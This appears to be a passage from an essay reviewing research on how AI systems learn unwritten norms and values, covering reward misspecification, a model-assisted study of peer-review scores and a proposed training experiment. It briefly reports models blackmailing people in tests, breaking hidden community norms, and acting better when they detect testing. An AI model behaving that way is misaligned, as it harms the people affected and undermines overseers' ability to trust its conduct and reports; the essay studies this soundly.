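Economists give several reasons why people leave such gaps in contracts. The parties can't foresee everything, and writing out every possibility costs more than it is worth. Some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or to prove in court. The parties may also prefer to leave a question to a judge who will know more when it arises. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think most of these reasons also apply to the reward functions that specify which outcomes an AI system should aim for, and that errors in them are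 therefore "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

The 3,307 values in the stress test form about 5.5 million pairs, and each pair may conflict in many situations. A 20,000-word document can't settle these conflicts one by one.

In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. Someone then puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A worker whose contract didn't cover vases either would walk around it. Law and custom fill that gap in her contract, so she knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed if she broke the vase.

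They want AI that can work out what the surrounding community would expect, as the worker does, because they consider it as impossible for developers to write a community's norms into the machine as to write a complete contract. For example, breaking the vase may be right if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, but wrong again if the patients consider the vase sacred and believe that breaking it would anger the gods.

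Their argument also counts against training mainly on values that are easy to codify. They cite economists' work on jobs where an employer can measure only some of the tasks. If a school pays teachers by test results, teachers may neglect creative problem-solving. Similarly, if a developer can easily check whether a model's advice fits the house rules but can't reliably score its tact, strong rewards for fitting the rules may make the advice less tactful. For instance, the model may recommend a formal complaint where a friendly word would do.

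Leibo and colleagues think that, since 2018, language models have made it easier to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, which researchers once considered hard. A language model can already predict which of the two someone is likely to want back, and a developer can simply tell it to behave like a human janitor. Leibo and colleagues think models fail because they lose track of their assigned role, not because they disregard side effects.

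This is a good reply to the claim that developers must spell out common sense, but a weaker one to the whole argument, because a model that knows about the vase may still break it. Claude Opus 5 finished almost all its errands in simulated communities but often broke their hidden norms while doing them. In the blackmail tests, some models described what they were doing as blackmail and did it anyway.

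### Using models to surface unwritten codes

If models have absorbed unwritten norms, people could use the models to put those norms into words. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science and Society* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes this, mainly so that people can criticise hidden standards and biases. Its example is peer review, in which scientists score one another's papers.

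The team collected scores and comments for 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, and sampled 5,000 pairs in which one paper had scored much higher than the other. It used OpenAI's o3-mini to generate five reasons why the higher-scoring paper might have seemed stronger, based on summaries of 50 pairs. The team checked these reasons against all 5,000 pairs, then used the model to generate new reasons from pairs that the existing ones didn't explain. After four rounds, the team had 20 reasons.

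When asked without any data what makes a paper strong, the model mostly gave respectable answers, such as theoretical rigour. After seeing the pairs, it put more weight on storytelling and on how a paper connects to other research. Reviewers' comments tended to mention the respectable qualities (a correlation of 0.49 with the model's initial answers) but not those that best explained the scores (−0.14). Bao and colleagues conclude that reviewers reward good storytelling without admitting it.

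The 20 reasons together covered 97% of the pairs, but that is easy to reach, since 20 independent reasons would cover as many if each fitted only 16% of the pairs. With so few reasons, a correlation of −0.14 is also hard to distinguish from zero. And papers that tell a good story may also be better in ways that reviewers noticed but a model did not detect from a summary. An experiment could test this by giving reviewers two versions of a paper that differ only in the storytelling.

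The study also gives only limited support to the idea that models already hold the unwritten code. Without data, the model gave the official account of good science, much as GPT-4o followed the official account of judging in the war crimes case. It gave the less official account only after it had seen which papers scored higher. Surfacing norms that people don't admit to may therefore require records of what they do. For neighbours, these might be a housing association's records of which complaints led to action.

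Once someone writes down an unwritten norm, people can decide whether they want models to follow it. For example, many would want a model to warn a young scientist that reviewers favour papers with a good story, but fewer would want the model to favour those papers when it scores them.

### From tracking norms to learning values

Even if researchers showed that models agree with people more on codified norms, this would not show that models learn codified values better, because agreement scores measure predictions, verdicts or advice. A model that can predict how much people dislike lying to a landlord will score well whether or not it would lie to one itself.

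If codified norms are easier to learn only because people write more about them, a developer can give an uncodified value the same advantage by generating text about it. A tenancy act affects pretraining only through the text that results from it. Anthropic generated millions of tokens of stories about good conduct, and a developer could do the same for tact or hospitality.

Written norms also tend to be narrower than values. "Quiet after 11 p.m." is a rule about noise, while consideration for others also covers dirty dishes and borrowed ladders. A model could learn the rule perfectly without becoming more considerate, just as training on dilemmas like those in the test made little difference in the audits. Explaining that neighbours need their sleep might carry over to more situations, whether or not the explanation comes with a rule.

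A direct test could use two values that a model already shows about equally, such as admitting mistakes and keeping confidences. Researchers would train half the copies of the model on documents that state and discuss a written rule about admitting mistakes, and on stories in which people keep confidences without any rule. The other copies would get a written rule about keeping confidences and stories in which people admit mistakes. Each value would get the same amount of text and equally good explanations. If the copies acted more reliably on whichever value came with a rule, writing the rule down would itself have helped.

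The researchers would have to test recall, advice and action separately, and in situations unlike the training text. About 480 trials in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between misbehaviour rates of 15% and 22%. They would also need several separately trained copies of the model, because repeated trials of one copy all reflect the same training run.

Models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested, and OpenAI warns that documents about alignment could make them better at recognizing tests. The researchers also could not rely on the reasons a model gives for its actions. According to Lindsey, newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, so a model could cite the right value but have acted for another reason.
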